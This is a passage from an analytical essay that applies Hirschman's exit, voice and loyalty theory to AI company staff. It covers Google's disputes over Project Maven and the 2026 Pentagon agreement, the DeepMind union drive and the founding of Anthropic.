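Loyalty was one of the most criticised parts of Hirschman's theory. The political theorist Brian Barry, reviewing the book in *Review Article* (1974), dismissed it as an "ad hoc equation-filler" that could account for almost any outcome. He also objected that whether to leave and whether to speak are separate decisions. An employee can stay and object, stay and keep quiet, leave quietly, or leave and object. Loyalty explains why someone stays but not why they would then speak, and Barry thought it might simply increase their capacity to "suffer in silence". In ordinary speech, he added, loyalty means both a reluctance to leave and a commitment to the organisation's welfare, which may require a member to try to change the organisation.

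Gehlbach used his bargaining model to show that two kinds of loyalty have different consequences. Reluctance to leave acts as an exit tax, which lowers the value of the outside option, qC. Commitment to changing the organisation acts as a voice subsidy, which lowers the cost of organising, w.

In the second row of the earlier table, the staff organise and are left with 0.35. Suppose they become more loyal, in one way or the other, while the company's fallback stays at 0.1:

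| Form of loyalty | Outside option (qC) | Cost of organising (w) | Policy (x) | Staff, after costs | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Exit tax | 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Voice subsidy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The exit tax leaves the staff 0.1 worse off and the leaders 0.1 better off. The staff still campaign, but they bargain from a weaker position because both sides know how much the staff would hate to leave. The voice subsidy doesn't change the policy, but it helps the staff because they find the same campaign less draining.

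An exit tax can also push silent staff into speaking, as Hirschman claimed, but they gain nothing from it. The staff in the third row of the earlier table had an outside option of 0.6 and kept quiet because the leaders already offered them 0.6. As loyalty lowers their outside option, the leaders offer less. At 0.5 the staff are on the point of organising. If they do, the policy rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the campaign uses up the whole 0.2 improvement. They are worse off than they were at 0.6, when they were less loyal and said nothing.

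A voice subsidy is better for the same group. If the cost of organising falls to 0.1 while the outside option stays at 0.6, they campaign, move the policy to 0.75 and keep 0.65. The leaders' payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Leaders therefore have good reason to want employees who can't bear to leave and much less reason to want employees who feel a duty to object, although they may describe both as dedicated to the mission.

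Gehlbach proposed telling the two apart by looking at how leaders treat loyal members. Loyalty is acting as an exit tax if loyal members get a worse deal than others, and as a voice subsidy if they only speak up more. He found signs of both in East Germany. Many of the 1989 protesters had stayed and kept silent through years when they could have left, which suggests an exit tax. Some of them then joined the opposition, perhaps because they felt a stronger obligation to organise.

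At an AI company, loyal researchers who never look for outside offers may miss the raises that go to colleagues who do. But they still benefit from any policy change the company makes to keep those colleagues, because it applies to everyone.

### Loyalty in ordinary workplaces

Studies of employees generally find that attachment to a job makes people less inclined to quit. The evidence that it makes them speak up is weaker, and one of the most direct tests found that it made them less likely to do so.

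Boroff and Lewin (1997), in *Loyalty, Voice, and Intent to Exit a Union Firm*, used 1991 data on non-management employees of a large multinational telecommunications company. They measured voice by how often employees filed grievances. Among employees who said the company had at some time treated them unfairly, the more loyal ones filed fewer grievances and were less likely to intend to leave. Both associations were strong. Boroff and Lewin concluded that loyal employees mostly suffered in silence, as Barry had feared.

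Boroff and Lewin studied only employees with a complaint, which rules out the possibility that loyal employees filed fewer grievances because they had less to complain about. These employees also had a union and a formal procedure for raising complaints. But the finding is a correlation, and fighting a grievance could make people less loyal. Loyal staff may also prefer to talk privately with their manager, which would not count as a grievance.

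Psychologists have mostly used a different scheme that gives loyalty another meaning, which can cause confusion. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) defined loyalty as waiting passively but optimistically for things to improve. That is a response to a problem, whereas Hirschman's loyalty is an attachment that might lead to several responses. The paper also added a fourth response, neglect, which covers lateness, absence, mistakes and reduced effort.

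They then asked how people's choice of response depends on how satisfied they had been before the trouble started, how good their alternatives were, and how much they had invested in the job. Investment meant whatever people would lose by leaving, including years of service, specialised training, pension rights and friends. Satisfaction and investment together come closest to what Hirschman meant by attachment.

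In the first study, 128 students imagined a job in which the supervisor had begun to give arbitrary instructions. Students whose imaginary job had been good were slightly more inclined to voice concerns than those whose job had been mediocre (6.70 against 6.25 out of 9), and much more inclined to wait patiently (5.23 against 3.53).

In the second study, Rusbult and colleagues sent questionnaires to 864 unionized employees of an American communications utility, and 473 replied. Those with more invested in the job were somewhat more inclined to speak up, but satisfaction made no significant difference. Good alternatives to the job had the strongest link with speaking up. Employees who were inclined to leave were also more inclined to speak up (a correlation of 0.21), while patient waiting was almost unrelated to speaking up (−0.03). Satisfaction, investment and alternatives together explained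 about a third of the variation in inclination to leave, but only 8% of the variation in inclination to speak up.

In the third study, 80 students worked in a simulated newsroom under a supervisor whose written comments grew harsher over three sessions, ending with "Are you awake!" Their inclination to speak up rose from 3.58 to 4.35 on a seven-point scale, and their inclination to leave rose from 3.08 to 3.91. They became less inclined to wait patiently. This resembles Hirschman's diagram, in which growing dissatisfaction brings more complaints and then thoughts of leaving.

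At the end, each student chose one of four memos to send to the supervisor. Of the 40 with a good alternative task, 16 asked to transfer, compared with 8 of the 40 without one. Almost the same number in each group asked for changes (11 and 12). So the questionnaires showed a fairly clear link between alternatives and voice, but the link did not appear when students had to pick a single response.

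The link also seems to conflict with Gehlbach's model, in which a better outside option makes staff less likely to organise. But he was modelling collective campaigns, while the voice in these studies was mostly individual, such as raising a problem with a supervisor. Someone with another job lined up has less to fear from that conversation but may still see no point in starting a campaign.

All three studies recorded what people said they would do, not what they did in a real job. Other surveys add evidence but don't settle the question. In *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, Rusbult and Lowery analysed a 1979 survey of United States federal employees and found that satisfaction and investment were associated with more voice and more patient waiting, which is closer to what Hirschman predicted. In *Predicting Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1989), Michael Withey and William Cooper followed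 two groups of employees over time and concluded that the patient employees looked more like people who were stuck than like supporters of the organisation.

Loyalty can also weaken when an employer breaks its word. Turnley and Feldman surveyed more than 800 managers for *The Impact of Psychological Contract Violations on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1999). Those whose employers had broken promises to them reported less loyalty and more exit, voice and neglect. A company that recruits people by promising to put safety first may get unusually devoted staff, but it also gives them a specific promise to hold it to.

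All these studies concern how employers treated their employees. A safety researcher's complaint is usually about what the company may do to everyone else, and Hirschman thought people behave differently in such cases.

### Staying because things are getting worse

A customer who switches brands no longer has to eat the bad food, but leaving often offers no such escape. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a society that depends on the public schools. Hirschman discussed such cases as public goods, or public evils when they do harm, because they affect everyone, including people who have left the organisation responsible. An engineer who quits an AI company because its systems might be dangerous still faces the same risk from them.

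In the diagram, growing disagreement brings a member closer to leaving. With a public evil, it can make leaving less attractive if members expect the organisation to behave even worse without them and know that they will live with the results. Hirschman put their reasoning as "the worse it gets the less can I afford to leave". He was thinking of officials in powerful states that could start a catastrophic war. He suggested that the more dangerous the policy, the more the world might need some spineless officials who had kept their objections to themselves and would still have influence when the crisis came.

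Many people who care about AI safety could make the same case for working at a company whose plans alarm them. But being unable to escape the consequences isn't enough to justify staying. People who have never worked at the company can't escape them either, and nobody thinks this obliges them to apply for a job there. Staying is justified only if the company behaves better than it would without them. Someone who can delay a product release may reasonably believe this, but it is harder to believe of a junior engineer among thousands.

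Some employees also say that if they left, someone else would do the same work. This seems to conflict with the claim that their presence makes a difference. Both can be true if the replacement would be just as capable but less willing to object, so the case for staying depends on how much the employee objects.

The American universities that kept their shares in companies they objected to had faced a similar choice. Hirschman cited *The Ethical Investor*, a book by John Simon and colleagues that grew out of discussions at Yale. It recommended selling shares in an offending company only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed, and warned that investors who sell to keep their hands clean risk "illusions about moral purity". But employees need a stronger reason for staying than shareholders do, because an engineer who stays at an AI company continues to build the thing they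 object to, while a university that keeps its shares in a polluting company adds nothing to the pollution. Even a safety researcher may help the company release a product sooner by making it acceptable to customers and regulators.

Hirschman was wary of the argument for staying. It lets people who stay for the salary or the status claim that they are acting in the public interest, and even enjoy feeling like secret martyrs. Because they have so many motives to stay, he thought, they are likely to stay too long. Working for a cause can also be rewarding in itself, so a safety researcher might stay for years while the company ignores the results.

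His condition was that such people speak at the decisive moment. Otherwise their patience has achieved nothing, and the organisation has benefited from their work. But someone who believes things are getting worse can always expect a more important moment later, and can use the same argument to put off speaking until then.

Managers may also work out that these critics will never leave. The critics find it harder to leave as the company behaves worse (in Gehlbach's terms, their exit tax rises), so the company has to concede less to keep them. By the decisive moment they may have no leverage unless they are prepared to abandon their argument for staying.

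Hirschman, drawing on an account by the former official James Thomson, described how the American government tolerated its internal doubters during the Vietnam War by giving each a recognised role. President Johnson is said to have greeted his aide Bill Moyers at a meeting as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what the doubters would say, so their colleagues could listen politely and discount it. This let the doubters feel they had done their duty and their colleagues feel they had considered both sides. A safety team that attends every launch meeting and never stops a launch may be in a similar position.

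Employees can make it harder to fool themselves about why they stay by choosing in advance which company decision would make them resign, and telling a colleague. If the company then makes that decision and they find a new reason to stay, they have learned something about their motives. The public evils argument is convincing for someone who has influence over a particular decision and would use it, but it is a weak general reason to stay at a company that is getting worse, because nothing the company did could count against it.

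### Voice from outside

People who leave over a public evil still have a reason to oppose it. Hirschman therefore thought their real choice was between fighting the organisation's policies from within and fighting them from outside. Voice from outside means public criticism or legal action by someone who has left. Barry's two decisions allow for this combination of leaving and objecting, so a dispute can continue after a resignation.

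Current employees learn of plans early and can object before the company has committed itself, but they risk dismissal and may have to keep their objections private. Former employees can speak to journalists, legislators and courts, and the company can't fire them. Having given up a good job also makes their criticism more believable. But their knowledge goes out of date, quickly in a field like AI, and they can no longer threaten to resign, so they depend on persuading other people to put pressure on the company.

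A company can weaken the voice of departing employees by attaching conditions to their exit. OpenAI's exit agreements once put departing employees' vested shares at risk unless they promised not to criticise the company. Such a term makes leaving more expensive and removes much of what a critic could hope to achieve by leaving. It also makes silence hard to interpret, because a former employee who says nothing may have had no complaint, or a serious one and a great deal of money at stake.

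Departures can also strengthen the critics who stay. In the East German negotiations of late 1989, the people negotiating with the government came from the more loyal part of the population, who wanted to change the country rather than leave it. Gehlbach suggested that their position was more credible because less loyal citizens could still leave. Similarly, a company may take criticism from loyal employees more seriously just after some of their colleagues have resigned, even if the loyal employees would never do so.

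## Google and military AI in 2018 and 2026

Google employees have twice organised against the company's work for the United States military. In 2018 Google let a contract lapse and promised not to build weapons. In 2026 it signed a much broader agreement soon after hundreds of employees had asked it not to. The employer and the customer were the same and the demands were similar, so comparing the two disputes gives some idea of why employees' leverage rises and falls.

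### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to analyse video from surveillance drones. Google supplied image-recognition software that picked out objects for human analysts to look at, and described this use as non-offensive. Critics pointed out that the military could use the results to choose targets.

Google's part in Project Maven became public in March 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) reports that 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April. They asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The number of signatures later passed 4,000. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then had about 85,000 employees, so the first 3,000 signatories were about 3.5% of the workforce. About a dozen people resigned over the project that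 spring. The software engineer Laura Nolan also left because of it.

In June 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Days later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In October Google also stopped bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required. Without those certifications it might have lost the bid anyway, so JEDI is weaker evidence of employee influence than Maven.

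The staff didn't get everything they asked for. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended, and its principles, which no outside body could enforce, still allowed military work on things other than weapons, such as cybersecurity and training. The employees had leverage over Google but very little over the Pentagon, which continued Maven without the company. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, took over the work, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. By 2026 the military had reportedly used Maven for targeting in its war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

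### Why Google gave way

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, attributed much of the employees' success to the scarcity of people who could do their jobs. Belfield's paper opens by quoting Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, who said that there "aren't enough researchers to go around" and that this gives individual researchers a lot of power.

Belfield examined five conditions that two labour scholars, Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, had linked to workers' bargaining power, and found that four of them favoured AI staff. Large technology companies sell products that need constant maintenance. They sell mostly to the public, so they are more sensitive to bad publicity than a company like Palantir, which has a few big clients. They depend on highly skilled people and can't operate with only a minimal staff. Demand for AI specialists exceeded supply, and those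 with little or no industry experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year, according to press reports.

AI staff also seemed willing to act on their objections. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The remaining condition, the legal and organisational structure of bargaining, favoured employers. Few technology workers belonged to a union, and many had signed agreements restricting what they could say publicly, even after leaving.

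Belfield also suggested that Google's managers and the Pentagon had thought they were the only parties whose consent mattered, and were unprepared when the employees' consent mattered too. In terms of Gehlbach's bargaining model, the dispute happened because Google's leaders misjudged their staff, a mistake they were unlikely to repeat.

All this shows that conditions favored the employees, but not that Google changed its mind because it feared losing researchers. Another employee success suggests that the scarcity of AI researchers was only part of the reason. In November 2018, 20,000 employees and contractors, most of them not AI researchers, walked out for a day over sexual harassment. They helped end a rule that made full-time staff settle such disputes in private arbitration instead of in court.

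Maven was also cheap to give up. Greene told employees that it was worth about $9 million, although emails that later reached the press showed that Google's sales staff hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. If Jäger and colleagues' estimates for German firms applied to an AI specialist on $400,000, replacing that person would cost roughly $260,000 to $1.1 million. Losing about 8 to 35 such specialists would therefore have cost Google as much as the $9 million contract brought in. At $250 million a year, it would have taken about 225 to 960 departures to match one year's revenue.

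These figures are very approximate. Some of those who resigned over Maven may not have been specialists, and revenue overstates the profit a company gives up. Even so, a dozen resignations could plausibly outweigh a $9 million contract but not a $250 million one.

Bad publicity probably mattered at least as much as either of these. Google's executives worried about it before any employee complained. In a September 2017 email that later leaked, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI in Google's cloud business, urged colleagues to avoid mentioning AI when announcing the contract, because the press would seize on it. When Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract, she reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company.

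This is hard to separate from employee leverage, because employees caused much of the publicity through their letter and resignations. Scarcity helped here too, since people who can easily find another job risk less by embarrassing their employer. The most likely account of 2018 combines all three causes. Google had a small contract that was damaging its reputation, and keeping it meant losing people who were hard to replace.

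### What changed before 2026

Google made organising harder after Maven. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan says the company cracked down on internal communication and shut its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. Some organisers had already found it exhausting to fight one project at a time. Two employees who circulated a letter in 2018 against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, complained to colleagues of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Staff have to organise again for each new project, while a company that loses one dispute can try again with a different contract.

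In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected and why, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google could not meet them.

Google refused the conditions and told Gebru that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. A manager also criticised an email she had sent to colleagues about the company's record on diversity. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had arrived too late for proper review and had overlooked relevant research, and that the company respected her decision to leave. Gebru said that she had not resigned but had expected to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google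 had fired her.

On either account, she set conditions for staying, and the company preferred losing her to meeting them. Managers who receive such a threat also learn that the employee may soon leave, and they can then choose the date themselves. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, and Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company, but Google did not reinstate her.

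The next large confrontation concerned Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against it at Google offices in New York and California, and Google dismissed about 50 people. The company said all of them had personally taken part in disruption inside its buildings. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign group behind the protest, said some had only been watching.

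The dismissals made organising riskier for everyone who remained. They also weakened the threat behind any future petition by showing that Google could bear to lose 50 people at once over a contract. The employees' demand was also very hard to grant. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. By the time of the sit-ins, Google would have had to break that contract to meet the demand, whereas it had only needed to let the Maven contract expire.

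In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its public principles. Hassabis denied that this was a compromise to keep pursuing advanced AI. He pointed to "much bigger geopolitical uncertainties" and said that Google needed to work with governments because nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted.

DeepMind's staff could cite older promises. Lovely recounts that when DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down a higher offer from Facebook and secured terms that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology. Google also agreed to an independent ethics board for any human-level AI that DeepMind built, but the board met only once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google responded by raising pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

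### The letters and agreement of 2026

By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, including on classified networks. Anthropic refused unless it could rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human oversight. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk".

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked the leaders of both companies to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported their argument that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. The argument was sensible, because a company that refuses a contract alone loses the business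 without stopping the work.

The letter had about 200 signatures when Axios wrote about it and more than 450 by the time of Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, when about half of the signatories had withheld their names from the public. By Lovely's count, it eventually gathered nearly 1,000 signatures from Google and over 100 from OpenAI. The organisers didn't work for either company, which may have helped after Google had closed many of its internal channels.

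Employees' promises of solidarity with one another don't bind their employers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company shared Anthropic's red lines, but OpenAI then signed an agreement with the Pentagon. The government carried out its threat against Anthropic and told the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

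In April, when news leaked that Google was close to a deal of its own, about 600 of its employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. This went further than the earlier letter. Google's staff cannot see what the military does with their models on a classified network, so a promise to avoid particular uses would be hard to check. One DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the letter later reached about 1,000 signatures. Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees by then, so even 1,000 signers were about 0.5% of the workforce, a seventh of the share that had signed against Maven.

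Google signed before the end of the month. On May 1 the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's agreement lets the military use Gemini, the company's family of AI models, for any lawful purpose. It states that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

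Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, concluded that Google must also remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI's contract appeared to contain a firmer guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, although OpenAI had published less of it.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. Turner's later essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes trying to make signing more difficult internally, raising the matter with Jeff Dean over lunch, and writing a framework for such contracts that nobody evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in. Dean had publicly criticised mass surveillance and signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, so Turner had at least one sympathetic listener near the top of the company. Turner later resigned.

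The researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan said that Google never clearly told staff that it was negotiating or had signed, and that some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter. When a company keeps a negotiation quiet, employees find it harder to organise before the decision is made.

### The union at DeepMind

In May 2026 employees at DeepMind's London office tried to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98% of the DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) had backed a request for recognition. Several headlines described this as a vote to unionise, but the other staff had not voted. If Google recognised the union, it would represent everyone in the office, about 1,000 people at the time.

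They wanted Google to

- stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI
- restore the promise about weapons and surveillance
- set up an independent body to oversee ethics
- let individuals refuse to work on projects they consider immoral

Ending all military use of its AI would require Google to give up contracts it had just signed, while letting employees refuse military work would allow it to keep every contract and reassign a few people.

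The organisers said they might hold "research strikes" if Google refused. Participants would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini significantly but continue with minor updates, so that managers couldn't easily tell who was taking part. This lowers the risk of organising, because a company can't readily dismiss people it can't identify, and the strikers lose no wages. But colleagues can't check who is keeping to the agreement either, so it is tempting to support the strike in theory and carry on working. Managers also can't tell a strike from an ordinary bad month. British law protects strikers from dismissal only if a union has called the action after a proper ballot, so it would not protect participants in a secret slowdown.

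On May 19 Google rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to hold talks through Acas, the British state conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters reported that this opened a period of 20 working days, or longer if both sides agreed, after which the unions could ask an independent committee to impose recognition.

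*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that, as of December 1, all 1,200 employees in the London office would soon vote on union recognition, which the union would win if more voted yes than no. Management now argued that the union could negotiate only over matters like hours and holiday pay, and not over which contracts employees work on. The law partly supports this argument, because Britain's compulsory recognition procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to include more. The union could therefore win the ballot and still have no right to bargain over the issue that led people to join it.

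A new law has also made recruitment easier by giving unions a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that, after the law changed, Google agreed in November to let Prospect, a different union, recruit at its British offices. In Gehlbach's framework, Parliament made organising easier after Google had spent several years making it harder.

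### Resignations after the agreement

More researchers left in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had supported the union drive, resigned publicly over contracts already in force. Her project used AI to reduce waste in the electricity grid. She told Breese that she had come to feel hypocritical talking about such work while nobody mentioned Project Nimbus, and that she now called the work "building the nice face of the devil". *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that other researchers who resigned warned that AI could select battlefield targets too quickly for meaningful human oversight.

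Liguori also published a term in DeepMind's employment contracts that barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. Current staff challenged it too, and Google said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Steinhorn reported that by December Google was considering changing existing contracts as well.

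Unlike the letters, this campaign won a concession within weeks, though the military agreement did not change. Liguori no longer had a job to lose and could speak to reporters. A lifelong ban on criticism is also hard to defend in public, and Google lost little by giving it up.

### Management's case

Google has argued throughout that much military work is harmless or beneficial. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was proud to support national security in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. Google also said it still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It has said that its work for Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence.

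Hassabis's 2025 argument is broader. If democracies are competing with authoritarian states and could lose, a company that withholds its best technology from a democratic government may do more harm than one that supplies it. A defender of the agreement could add that voters can remove a government but not Google's managers or engineers, so elected officials and courts should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Employees who object would then have the same remedies as any other citizen.

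The disagreement is largely about whether the law is a strong enough limit. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that American agencies can already buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts to mass surveillance that current law permits. An agreement limited to lawful uses would not stop that. The argument about democracy is also a better case for working with the military in general than for these particular terms, since Anthropic was willing to supply the Pentagon subject to two exceptions. Google's strongest practical point is that refusing had become dangerous, as Anthropic's treatment showed.

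### Which explanation fits

The same four pieces of information are available for both disputes, though some are much less certain than others.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did staff ask for? | An end to Maven and a ban on building warfare technology | No classified work; later, an end to American and Israeli military use, the old promise restored, ethics oversight and a right to refuse |
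| How easily could they leave? | Easily, if they were AI specialists | Still easily for top researchers, but most large rivals had signed similar agreements |
| What would their leaving have cost? | Possibly more than a $9 million contract brought in | Probably a lot at DeepMind, less elsewhere in the company |
| What changed? | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build weapons | Google signed, and later agreed to relax its ban on criticism |

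Current and former employees who spoke to Fortune mostly blamed the fact that workers had become easier to replace. Laura Nolan said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position, and that companies wanted to spend the money on AI that they thought might even replace engineers. In July 2026 union leaders gave Pichai a petition in which 4,500 workers asked for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That was several times the number who had signed against classified work. Threats to quit are unlikely to put pressure on an employer when employees are worried about keeping their jobs.

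This explanation is convincing for much of Google but not for DeepMind, whose staff led the opposition. Steinhorn's sources said that DeepMind had not laid anyone off in years, that managers worried about people leaving, and that AI was changing so fast that newcomers could hardly keep up. Lovely described researchers at the leading companies as irreplaceable for now. Both writers sympathise with the union, and their sources have reason to emphasise their own importance, but the pay that companies offer such researchers supports their claims. If being hard to replace were enough to give employees influence, DeepMind's researchers should have had at least as much in 2026 as Google's AI specialists had in 2018.

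Larger contracts explain part of the difference. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, more than 20 times the value that Greene put on Maven. Even so, $200 million is less than 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's annual revenue, so Google could have afforded to refuse it. Google was more likely attracted by the prospect of becoming a long-term supplier to the American government, which is much harder to value.

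The small number of signatures is consistent with organising having become riskier. Google had dismissed protesters, closed the forums where employees used to organise, and said little about the negotiations. But this explains why few people objected better than it explains why Google ignored those who did. If the 600 signatories had included most of the people who make Gemini work, their small number would hardly have mattered.

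Rivals were also willing to take the work in 2018, and Palantir did, so their willingness alone can't explain why Google behaved differently in 2026. But it mattered more in 2026, when Google could describe itself as one of a "broad consortium" instead of defending an unusual decision alone. An engineer who wanted to leave over the agreement would also have found similar terms at OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Anthropic was an exception, but it could hire only a limited number of people.

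Government pressure is the clearest new factor. In 2018 Google could drop Maven and lose little more than the contract, but in 2026 the government had just told every defence contractor to stop using a competitor's products. The researchers may have been as valuable to Google as ever, but satisfying them had become far riskier.

Pressure can't fully explain Google's decision. Google removed its promise about weapons a year before the confrontation with Anthropic, and afterwards told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Its leaders seem to have wanted military business, and the threat against Anthropic gave them another reason to take it. Outsiders can't tell whether they would have refused if refusing had been safe.

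The influence of publicity is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in contracts. OpenAI signed first and took most of the criticism, including customer boycotts. Altman then called its deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google signed later and attracted much less attention. Its only concession in 2026, on the ban on criticism, came after weeks of news coverage. In these cases, companies made concessions when outsiders were watching and when they could do so without serious harm to their business. This fits Belfield's point about consumer-facing firms better than his emphasis on scarce talent.

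Timing also weakened the 2026 resignations. In 2018 Google knew that people were leaving before it decided whether to renew Maven. In 2026 the best-known resignations came after Google had signed the agreement, and reports of the two letters mention no threat to resign. When Google signed, Turner posted that the company had also accepted that it could not veto how the government used its models. After that, even managers who agreed with the staff could do little about a particular use without breaking or renegotiating the agreement.

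The higher stakes of refusing, raised further by government pressure, therefore best explain why the outcomes differed. The difficulty of organising was a second cause. Employees being easier to replace explains less than many of them believe, at least among researchers. One DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct and had always depended on making controversial projects too much trouble to be worth continuing. By that standard, the most important demand to follow is the right to refuse work on such projects. Granting it wouldn't require Google to defy the Pentagon, so if the union wins its ballot and Google still rejects the demand, government pressure will be a much weaker excuse.

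## Leaving for a rival, from the founding of Anthropic to the hiring contest of 2025 and 2026

Most of the Google employees who objected to military work stayed and kept arguing. In late 2020, a group of senior OpenAI staff gave up arguing, left and founded a competitor, Anthropic. Hirschman's account of the Nigerian railway suggests that their departure should have eased the pressure on OpenAI's managers, because the members who care most about quality, and would complain the most, leave first.

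### The split at OpenAI

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for a *Wall Street Journal* account that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and first considered quitting in 2017, after Greg Brockman, one of its founders, floated the idea of selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason.

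Elon Musk, OpenAI's main funder, left in 2018, and Sam Altman took charge. Amodei was ready to leave, but agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not run the organisation. Altman promised, but Amodei had no way to enforce it, and he soon learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job.

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela had more success with narrower demands. When Brockman wanted to join the project that produced OpenAI's GPT language models, Daniela, who co-led it, offered to step down rather than work with him, and Altman kept Brockman off it. In 2019 Dario asked for a promotion to vice-president of research and got it, but he agreed to use less voice in return. Altman's email to the board recorded that he had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

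The truce lasted a few months. Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. Late in 2020, when a group was already forming around Dario Amodei to start a new company, Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Within weeks the Amodeis and nearly a dozen others had left. Daniela Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. Contrary Research names Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark among the former OpenAI staff who became co-founders of Anthropic.

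In a parting memo, Dario Amodei contrasted "market" companies such as OpenAI, which hope to improve the world by selling useful products, with "public-good" companies, which would study the dangers and opportunities of advanced AI. He thought the ideal mix was three parts public good to one part market. In a 2026 interview quoted by Business Today (2026), he gave a blunter reason for leaving: "why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision". He added that he did not trust the people he was arguing with.

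OpenAI's public account at the time was friendly. In a statement reproduced in the forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, Altman thanked Amodei and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with the new venture. Brockman came to see the split as a difference of philosophy that went back to an argument in 2016, when he wanted AI developers to tell the whole American public what was coming and Amodei thought it better to tell the government first.

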